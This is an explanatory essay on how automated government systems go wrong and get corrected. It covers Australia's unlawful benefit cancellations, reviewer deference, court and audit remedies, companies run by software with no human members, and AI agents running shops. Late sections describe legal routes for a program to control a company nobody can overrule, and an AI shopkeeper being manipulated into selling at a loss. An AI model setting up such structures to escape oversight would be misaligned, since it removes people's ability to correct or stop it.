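Since July 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks, such as job applications and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy. Services Australia pays and cancels benefits, while contracted employment companies set most people's tasks and report failures. Largely automated software connects their work.

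Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether they can do the tasks, they enter a penalty zone. The first failure there costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. A third failure cancels the benefit, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

The law used to require cancellation at that point unless the person had a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so an official now had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate even when the person had no reasonable excuse. It might not be appropriate if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

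The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the offices kept working as before. An official investigated the third failure and, if the excuse wasn't good enough, recorded this in the computer. The program then cancelled the payment automatically, as it had since 2018. It gave officials no way to decide against cancellation, and they didn't consider the question themselves. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

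The employment department had asked for the amendment, but believed it would only bring the law into line with existing practice. In April 2021, Services Australia noticed that the draft bill removed "must" and wrote that it was critically important to meet about this and other changes. After the meeting, the employment department replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

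In the employment department, the policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment meant. Later quality checks missed the problem because both agencies assumed automatic cancellation was lawful.

Outside lawyers advising on a separate issue raised this one in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it, and told the Commonwealth Ombudsman only in late November. The Ombudsman thought the draft advice was reason enough to act. The department, in the Ombudsman's view, appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of taking it on itself.

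The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

For the first 17 months, the people responsible thought the software was fine, so nobody was weighing the cost of new software against the harm, and lock-in doesn't explain that period. The next ten months fit the lock-in model better, because the department knew there might be a problem and job seekers bore nearly all of the harm.

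### Why the repair has taken so long

The software was only seven years old when the consultancy Deloitte reviewed it, but it already had most of the problems of a much older system. Its designers had intended staff to change its behaviour by editing a set of rules. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) found that programmers had often written fixes directly into the code instead, leaving thousands of lines that were duplicated, contradictory or needlessly complicated. There was no complete record of which code implemented which rule, so any change required extensive manual work across several databases. The department had no dedicated budget for maintaining the core system, though Deloitte thought this only partly explained the deterioration.

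The software had been keeping some people in the penalty zone too long, and two related faults affected 1,165 people. IT staff found the first fault in April 2020, but the department didn't release a fix until 2023. That fix introduced a new fault, which wrongly penalised another 73 people.

In September 2024 the department paused a second kind of cancellation, for people who don't get back in touch with the employment service within four weeks, but the system still cancelled another 45 people's payments by mistake. Deloitte also found no evidence that the software had ever had a function for officials to exercise discretion.

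The first published version of Deloitte's report cited works that don't exist. Deloitte acknowledged using AI to prepare the report and refunded part of its fee, and the matter came up at a Senate hearing in October 2025, according to the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025). But the findings about the code don't depend on the false references, because they come from examining the system and interviewing staff. The department also told the Ombudsman that the software and its decision-making had not sufficiently reflected the law.

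By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received compensation totalling about A$873,000, an average of roughly A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process unfair because anyone claiming more had to find old records to prove losses caused by the agency's error. The government then set aside A$44 million for known faults and other processes, and The Point (2026) reports that most of it will go towards human decision-makers. That is a large sum for restoring human judgement to parts of one penalty system, even though Services Australia still had officials who assessed excuses.

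Other parts of the framework kept running. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) counted a million payment suspensions in a year. A suspension withholds someone's money, usually until they do what the employment service has asked.

Simon Duggan, secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, told a Senate committee that the remaining repairs needed substantive changes to IT systems, procedures and training, Shepparton News reports. On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancelling payments to people who don't get back in touch within four weeks and suspending payments to people who refuse work. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says that before the pause the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the same rules. The centre argues that the department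 hasn't shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions.

The cancellations covered by the 2022 amendment are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once people are involved in the decisions as the law requires. If so, the agencies will have taken nearly five years to implement a one-word change. The 2022 law also required the secretary to issue safeguards for digital services, which were still in draft when the department consulted the public in September 2026.

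Lock-in made it hard to run the penalties lawfully, but the department could still stop the main group of unlawful cancellations in July 2024 without replacing any software.

### Whether AI coding tools end lock-in

Much of the cost of replacing an old system comes from finding out what it does, and AI coding tools can help a great deal with that. They can read code whose author retired decades ago, describe its rules in plain English, and draft tests and a new version. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Morgan Stanley had used its own AI tool to review nine million lines of old code that year, which by the bank's estimate saved developers 280,000 hours. AI tools have improved considerably since then.

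In the invented example above, the operator would replace its system if the yearly cost of doing so fell from 13 to below 11.5, a fairly modest saving. But the same tools also make it cheaper to patch the old system. If they cut the cost of replacement from 13 to 9 and the cost of running the old system from 20 to 17, keeping the old system would cost the operator 18.5 and replacing it would cost 19. The operator would still keep the old system, and the public would still pay for the harm.

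Translating old code also preserves its mistakes. A perfect translation of the Australian software into a modern language would have kept cancelling payments automatically. To correct it, somebody had to compare the program with the amended law, see that officials now had a choice, and design a step for them to make it. An AI tool might well have detected the problem if someone had given it both the code and the law. But Services Australia's staff had noticed the change of wording in 2021, and the employment department told them it made no difference.

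AI tools could also fill new systems with code nobody understands. Programmers made the Australian system nearly unmanageable within seven years by adding quick fixes, and a tool that writes fixes in minutes could have the same effect sooner. Staff can at least ask the tool to explain the code later, which they can't do with a programmer who has retired. But somebody has to be able to tell whether the explanation is right; Deloitte published its false references because nobody had checked them properly.

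If an agency no longer has anyone who can do this, its new software may be expensive to run. Suppose AI cuts the cost of replacement from 13 to 8, but the new system's running cost rises from 10 to 14 because every change needs outside specialists. Switching then costs 22 in total, compared with 21.5 for keeping the old system, so the operator keeps it.

An agency could use some of its savings to pay for checks. It could run both systems on the same cases for several months and have staff who know the law review every difference. They would also need to review a sample of cases in which the systems agreed, since both could be wrong in the same way. This requires people who can decide a case without either program, and an agency that no longer has them would have to train some first.

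## What corrects or stops an automated system

If an agency keeps people who can decide a case without its software, they may notice when the software is wrong. If they miss the error or can't act on it, correction depends on appeals, courts, journalists, auditors and legislatures. Harari calls much the same things self-correcting mechanisms.

Nearly all of these helped end a scoring tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019. The tool gave each unemployed person points on 24 items, including age, disability and obstacles to finding work, and then put them in one of three groups. People in the middle group could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the lowest group, about a third of the unemployed, could apply for very little.

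### The official who reviews the output

Clerks in the job centres could change the group that the computer proposed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, though 49.3 per cent of clerks had done it at least once. To make a change, a clerk had to type in a justification, and a message on the screen warned that the system recorded all changes. Clerks were also short of time. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, adds that clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

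A low override rate may mean that reviewers are failing or that the tool is accurate and rarely needs overriding, so it has to be compared with the tool's error rate. If the Polish tool had put one person in ten in the wrong group, the clerks would have corrected only about 6 per cent of its errors, even if every change they made was right.

The override rate also leaves out the influence clerks had before the computer calculated anything. They asked open questions and picked the closest answers from a fixed list. The list of 22 obstacles to work didn't include homelessness, so one clerk entered "too much competition" for some homeless people. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the score. Clerks therefore used a good deal of judgement, which can add errors as easily as remove them, and the unemployed person couldn't see which answers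 they had ticked.

In 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on when reviewers defer to software. The experiments took place in the Netherlands and had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence.

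In the second experiment, though, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference. This pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, with civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

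In the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Reviewers like these could catch an error that contradicts what they already believe, but they would probably miss one that matches their prejudices.

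Newer AI models also produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. The researchers put errors into half of the advice one group saw. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent among doctors who saw only correct advice. All the doctors had received training in using AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight by having about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

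Many governments rely on human reviewers to make automated decisions acceptable. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies help agencies justify using bad algorithms, because an agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard.

The evidence supports Green's first criticism, but it doesn't show that reviewers are useless. Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed MiDAS's fraud findings about half as often when an investigator had also been involved as when the computer had decided alone. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Reviewers seem most likely to help if they have time to form their own view from the original evidence, and if disagreeing with the computer takes no more effort than agreeing.

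Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that their proposed oversight works. The public would then review this evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. These requirements would have been a serious obstacle for the Polish tool. But the agency would still produce much of the evidence itself, and the officials behind Robodebt showed how easily an inconvenient legal opinion can fail to reach the people who approve a scheme.

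### Accountability sinks

A reviewer who spots an error may have no power to correct it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that delegates decisions to a rulebook or procedure, leaving no one who can answer for the result. In one of his examples, from 1999, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport used an industrial shredder to kill hundreds of ground squirrels that had arrived without the right import papers. The staff were following instructions written by someone who was not there.

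Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it. A passenger whose flight is cancelled may shout at the employee at the gate, but the employee can't reinstate the flight, and the managers who could don't hear her. The information that something has gone wrong never reaches anyone able to act on it. Davies builds on Stafford Beer, who thought of organisations as systems that need such information to stay under control.

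Accountability sinks can also be useful. An official who has no power to alter a grant can't take a bribe to alter it, and a fixed rule protects her from angry applicants. They cause trouble when an applicant with a good case has no other way to reach someone who can change the decision.

The Polish tool had most of the features Davies describes. Clerks could blame the computer, and the ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules, calling them "not public information". In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to carry out and found differences well beyond those needed to turn a statute into code. They traced these largely to the labour ministry and the employment service, whereas Bovens and Zouridis would have led one to suspect the system's designers. People were still responsible for the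 political choices, although the software had hidden who they were.

### What an appeal needs

To appeal a decision, people need to know that it has been made and why, and to reach a person who can change it before it does lasting harm. The Polish tool met none of these conditions. One unemployed man told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he didn't know which group he was in, or even what the groups were. Official guidance advised clerks to conceal the questionnaire so that people couldn't tailor their answers, and there was no procedure for appealing the result.

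Another Polish system shows that a fairly simple remedy can work. Since 2013, clinics and hospitals have used the e-WUŚ software to check whether patients have public health insurance. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), the software made thousands of mistakes because of wrong or outdated data. The government therefore allowed patients to sign a statement disagreeing with the result, see the doctor anyway, and bring proof of insurance within two weeks. Patients still have to prove that the record is wrong, but they get treatment in the meantime, whereas the Dutch parents had to argue their case after losing their childcare benefit. The remedy works less well for migrants without a national identity number and for homeless people without documents.

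Appeals also correct one case at a time, which may cost an agency very little. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly takes €500 from each of 10,000 people, and 3 per cent of them appeal. If all 300 win, the agency can comply with every ruling by returning €150,000 and still keep €4.85 million. Robodebt continued in much the same way despite its many tribunal defeats. To correct the rule itself, someone has to notice that the successful appeals have a common cause and be able to make the agency act on it.

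### What a court can review

A court can strike down the rule as well as the decision, but it needs a claimant with money or allies, and enough information to judge how the system works. In Poland, the digital rights organisation Panoptykon used freedom of information law to ask for details of the tool that scored unemployed people, and had to go to court to get some of them. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, notes that the scoring rules became public only after the judgment. Some unemployed people then used the rules to game the score, as the ministry had feared, but others could now see why they had been put in a particular group.

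The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against the scheme in 2018. The court held that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use, rather than leaving this to the government. The judgment didn't depend on whether the scores were accurate or fair, so the government could have tried to keep the tool by asking parliament to pass a more detailed law.

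The Dutch government lost a broader case over System Risk Indication (SyRI). From 2014, Dutch law allowed public bodies to combine files on people's work, benefits, taxes, housing and much else, usually for everyone in a chosen neighbourhood. Software then compared the files with a risk model and produced a list of people for investigators to consider. Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued in March 2018, and the largest trade union federation later joined them.

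In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it, but held that the law lacked sufficient safeguards to justify the intrusion. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, saying that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal.

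Secrecy helped the Post Office because English criminal courts presumed that Horizon was working. It counted against the Dutch state, since the judges in The Hague expected the state to justify its own system. Courts seem to be much better at correcting software when whoever holds the data bears the burden of proof.

The SyRI judgment came six years after the legislation was introduced, and the case spent about two of those years in court. The judgment ended one legal scheme but not the practice of combining data to look for fraud. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", which covers data sharing between public bodies and private partners.

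### European rules on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

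Green points out that the word "solely" creates a loophole, because an agency can have an employee approve each decision without really considering it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A score that clerks accept more than 99 times in 100, as in Poland, seems to fit that description, though a court would have to look at how the clerks used it.

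In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people can demand of automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, which procedures and principles had been applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights.

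The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that decide on public benefits, jobs or credit, or that assist the police. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation using it must give them training and authority, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Someone harmed by such a system before then must rely mainly on data protection, discrimination and administrative law.

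These duties may also miss some of the most harmful software. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's income averaging, which produced false debts, would almost certainly fall outside the definition of AI.

### Journalists, auditors and legislatures

Journalists cannot stop an automated system themselves, but they can show hundreds of isolated people that they have the same problem. To do this, they need victims willing to talk and documents that support the victims' accounts. They can do it most easily when each victim has lost something definite, such as a home or a job. It is much harder to report on a tool that slightly reduces each of 100,000 people's chances of getting on a training course.

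Auditors can find problems that nobody has complained about, because they have a right to see the records. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the job-centre tool and concluded that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the lowest group, where they could get little help. But auditors can usually only recommend changes, which a minister or parliament must be willing to make.

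A legislature can end a system for everyone at once, but only if its members know that the problem exists, find time for it and are willing to admit that a law they passed has failed. The Polish government chose to abolish its job-centre tool by December 2019 instead of rewriting the law to satisfy the Constitutional Court. The tool was unpopular by then, and in an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres said it was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. A different government had introduced it, which probably made it easier to drop, much as American agencies are more likely to be terminated under a president from another party.

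### How cancelled systems came to an end

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, provides the broadest evidence that governments do stop using such systems. It documents 61 systems that were paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 31 had already been in use and 12 were still in development or testing. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, so they provide little evidence of how hard it is to stop a system once it is running.

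The most common reason for cancellation, in 31 of the 61 cases, was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked. Protest or criticism from civil society played a part in 26 cases, critical journalism in 24 and legal action in 19. Most cancellations had several causes, so these counts overlap. Among the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Agencies often abandon software because it doesn't do its job, but outside pressure seems to matter more once the software is in use.

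Redden and colleagues studied 12 cases more closely. The table gives their dates for five of them, along with the Polish tool.

| System | Years | Main reason for ending |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse prediction, New Zealand | 2012–2015 | A minister rejected a trial that would have observed children without intervening |
| Child safety scores, Illinois | 2015–2017 | The agency found the predictions unreliable |
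| Family risk profiling, Hackney, London | 2015–2019 | Poor data and few of the expected benefits |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014–2020 | Court judgment |
| Reoffending risk tool, Durham police, England | 2016–2020 | The work needed to keep the model up to date |
| Job-centre profiling, Poland | 2014–2019 | Constitutional ruling and political criticism |

The time from start to finish for the dated systems in the 12 case studies ranges from one to 11 years, with a median of four. Some of that time was spent on development, before the systems affected anyone.

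*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, uses 40 cases to examine how algorithms come to be abandoned. It describes six steps. Someone notices a harm (discovery), works out the algorithm's role in it (diagnosis) and tells others (dissemination). People then argue with the operator (dialogue), who decides whether to abandon the algorithm (decision) and, if so, removes it (death). The steps can repeat.

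The sequence helps explain why correction is slow even when each step works fairly well. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five steps has an 80 per cent chance of success and that a failure at any of them leaves the system running. Only about one harmful system in three would pass all five steps. In addition, claimants or front-line staff tend to discover the harm, while the decision to correct or stop the system belongs to a manager or minister who may have proposed it.

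### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam stopped a system before it was in general use. The city spent several years and about half a million euros on Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an account in June 2025. The city had followed most of the advice that critics of such systems give. It left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, tested it for bias and consulted a council that represented welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

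Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality more often than others. The developers adjusted the weight given to different cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the difference. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it later that year.

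Amsterdam had decided in advance what the model had to achieve and collected the evidence before anyone depended on the result. It still had caseworkers who could assess applications, so it could easily go back to its old procedure. If the city had been using the model fully for ten years, had fewer caseworkers and had already budgeted for the savings, the same test results might well have led it to adjust the model again instead of abandoning it.

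### The systems nobody has heard about

The public knows about Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal because correction eventually worked. If it had failed completely, the victims would still look like thieves, cheats or careless form-fillers. Studying famous scandals therefore overstates how reliably such systems get corrected, because it leaves out the cases where correction failed.

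The count of 61 cancelled systems has the same limitation, because the total number of seriously flawed systems is unknown. Cancelling 61 would be an impressive record if governments had been running 100 such systems, but a very poor one if they had been running 5,000. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to identify patterns with certainty when governments keep no registers of the systems they use. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur add that research comparing code with the law is rare because agencies and suppliers often restrict access to the code.

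The four-year median is misleading for a similar reason, because it covers only systems that ended. Suppose ten harmful systems started in 2014, three closed after four years and the other seven are still running. A researcher who looked only at the closed ones would report a median life of four years, although most of the ten had lasted more than a decade.

Scandals can also lead newspaper readers to overestimate the proportion of public software that does serious harm, because a system that pays people correctly every month doesn't make the news. We can't determine that proportion from the known cases.

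Auditors could use a random sample to estimate how many automated systems cause serious harm that goes uncorrected. If a country had a complete register of its systems, they could choose 50 at random and examine them thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained. If they found such harm in five, the best estimate for the whole register would be 10 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 22 per cent. Even that rough figure would be better evidence of how common uncorrected harm is than another dozen scandals. But the register would have to include simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and the auditors would need to talk to people the software had turned away, since an agency's own records may not show the harm.

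## Organisations that could run without people

Courts and ministers stop an automated system by taking away something it needs, such as its legal powers, its budget or its software. An organisation that could get these things for itself would be much harder to stop. Harari thought a company with no human in charge would first need a state to grant AIs legal personhood, but an American law professor had argued years earlier that a careful founder could set up such a company under existing law.

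### A company with no members

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Shawn Bayern, 2014) bases its argument on the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners, called members, aren't personally liable for its debts. An LLC can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it is run.

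*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps by which a program could come to control a company. A founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program determines. She transfers the computers and the rights to the software to the company. Then she gives up her membership, which leaves nobody inside the company who could overrule the program.

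The last step is doubtful because a model statute that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Such a gap can arise innocently, for example when the owner of a family company has died and the children haven't yet taken over. But the 90-day rule isn't among those the statute says an operating agreement cannot change, so Bayern concludes that the founder can override it in that agreement.

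In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) objects that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules sometimes let an LLC continue without members. Bayern seems right about definitions. But the New York rules are meant to give heirs time to take over, which is weak support for a company that will never have an owner, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

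Bayern also offers two ways round it. The founder could create two companies, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both, so that each has a member but neither has a human one. Or she could keep human members but make them powerless. Suppose the agreement names 1,000 scattered strangers as members and requires 990 of them to approve any change. If she pays 20 of them always to vote no, at most 980 can approve, so no change can pass.

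If even one state allows companies to run without people, they can operate in the other states too, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. In a piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could now prevent such companies.

### Corporations, copies and hidden owners

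In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018) doubts that an LLC can exist without members but accepts that two LLCs can own each other. He also extends the argument to corporations. Bayern had thought it could not apply to them because their directors must be human, but LoPucki points out that Delaware lets a corporation's founding document replace the board with something else. He tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, which is managed by an LLC and has no board. Delaware issued the charter and later accepted an annual report that named no director.

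LoPucki's experiment shows what a registry will accept, but a judge might be stricter if somebody challenged the company. He also completed the annual report himself, so BA 230 wasn't running without people.

Bayern and LoPucki disagree about the danger. Bayern sees few drawbacks, because software with one willing human helper can already do nearly everything such a company could. LoPucki answers that most people would stop short of utter ruthlessness, and that the authorities can threaten a human helper with prison, which they can't do when software alone runs the company.

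A company that runs without people could also set up copies of itself in other jurisdictions. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning such companies. On average, one of the ten would not ban them. If the jurisdictions decided independently, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one would not ban them, though the chance would be lower if governments copied one another's laws.

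Investigators might struggle to find these companies. Researchers led by the political scientist J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification. LoPucki wanted the law to ban algorithms from controlling companies and to make every company name its real owners. He cited an estimate that an American bill on ownership had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

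Several US states have changed their business law to accommodate businesses run by code (Reyes, 2021). Wyoming's law, as passed in 2021, required that the code of a company managed by algorithm could be updated, which makes it possible for someone to correct it.

Bayern's argument concerns private legal rights. An LLC can own a building or sue a customer, but it cannot fine a driver or stop a benefit unless a public body has given it that power. The argument therefore applies much better to a credit agency or a debt collector than to a welfare office. A private company of this kind would still need a founder to set it up and courts to enforce its contracts. Once set up, it could continue to exist legally without anyone's active approval, as long as it paid its annual fees and kept an address for legal papers.

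### How software can hold money

Banks usually want to know who their customers are, which would make it difficult for a company without people to use one. Bitcoin, the first widely used cryptocurrency, avoids this problem. It keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger with copies on many computers. Anyone with the right secret key can spend the coins attached to it, and a program can use a key as easily as a person can.

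The hard part of designing Bitcoin was preventing people from spending the same coin twice when there was no bank to check. Computers on the network compete to add payments to the ledger by doing a repetitive calculation, and the winner receives new coins. If two versions of the ledger conflict, the network accepts the one that took more computing work to produce.

Bayern imagined a program that stores backup files for customers. It would take payment in bitcoin and spend the money on disk space. In the same way, a program could run a network of vending machines by paying people to install and refill them.

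Later blockchains such as Ethereum also store programs, known as smart contracts, that can hold money and pay it out under set conditions. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses them to manage its funds. Its members typically hold tokens that let them vote. If they vote to pay a designer $5,000, the smart contract releases the money, and no treasurer can block the payment.

People still do much of the work. They propose the payments and vote on them. On Ethereum, a smart contract does nothing until someone outside it, or another program with its own key, sends it a transaction and pays a fee. Other people run the computers and write the updates. Bayern notes that even Bitcoin's developers distributed data specifying which version of the payment history users' software should accept.

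These people can also overrule the code. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in an Ethereum organisation called The DAO and drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The code had permitted the withdrawal, but the next month most of the network switched to new software that moved the money back.

### The case against Ooki DAO

Ooki DAO ran an online trading platform. Its founders had transferred control of the platform from their company to token holders. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, the founders told the token holders that this would make the platform "enforcement-proof". In September 2022 the founders and their company agreed to pay the CFTC $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO.

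The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through a help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Outside groups filed briefs on whether this was valid. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that the judge upheld this method because the CFTC had given enough grounds to treat the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without forming a company.

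Nobody came to court to defend the Ooki DAO, so the judge ruled against it by default in June 2023. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that anyone who defended it would have risked personal liability. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person and Orders the Shutdown* (2023) reports that he found the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and had broken the Act. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading and registration bans. The DAO's website was also ordered closed, and the order covered the firms that hosted it or registered its domain name.

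A default judgment is a weak precedent, since nobody argued the other side. The order also couldn't delete programs from a blockchain. But most customers presumably used the website, and the firms behind it had offices and owners.

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change its main smart contracts. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction those contracts under the law it had used, because nobody could own them and so they weren't property. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The contracts can persist for as long as Ethereum does, even if their developers are convicted, but they do nothing unless somebody chooses to use them.

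### Customers or an endowment

How a program gets its money matters more than where it keeps it. Bayern's storage business would have to satisfy its customers, as a bakery does, and would differ only in having no owner.

A program with an endowment could keep running without customers. If a founder left it $1 million and it cost $25,000 a year to run, it could continue for 40 years without earning anything, provided the money kept its value. LoPucki suggests that people might use companies run by algorithms to promote their political views or manipulate their descendants after they die. Such a company would serve a human purpose, but possibly one that no living person shared.

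### AI agents that run shops

A fixed program could run a simple business for years, but it couldn't adapt if a supplier closed or the law changed. An organisation without people would need AI agents to adapt. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

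The shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. Claudius also gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers. It also opened a second shop in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on. The Decoder credits better software and "more bureaucracy". For example, Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

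It remained open to manipulation and made legal mistakes. It was once ready to fix a price in advance for a bulk purchase of onions, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street with an AI manager called Luna, a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. This is a more realistic test than selling from an office fridge, because the earlier shops had free premises, friendly customers and people from Andon Labs to handle restocking. Their profits are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could stay in business among strangers. Even Luna's shop needed a tenant that a court would recognise, and an AI model has no such legal standing.

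### How long agents can work unaided

METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Its January 2026 figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about three and a half hours.

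Most offices could not function if half their tasks failed. An agent with that failure rate would complete five tasks in a row, with no chance to repair a failure, only about 3 per cent of the time. In practice, people often step in. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

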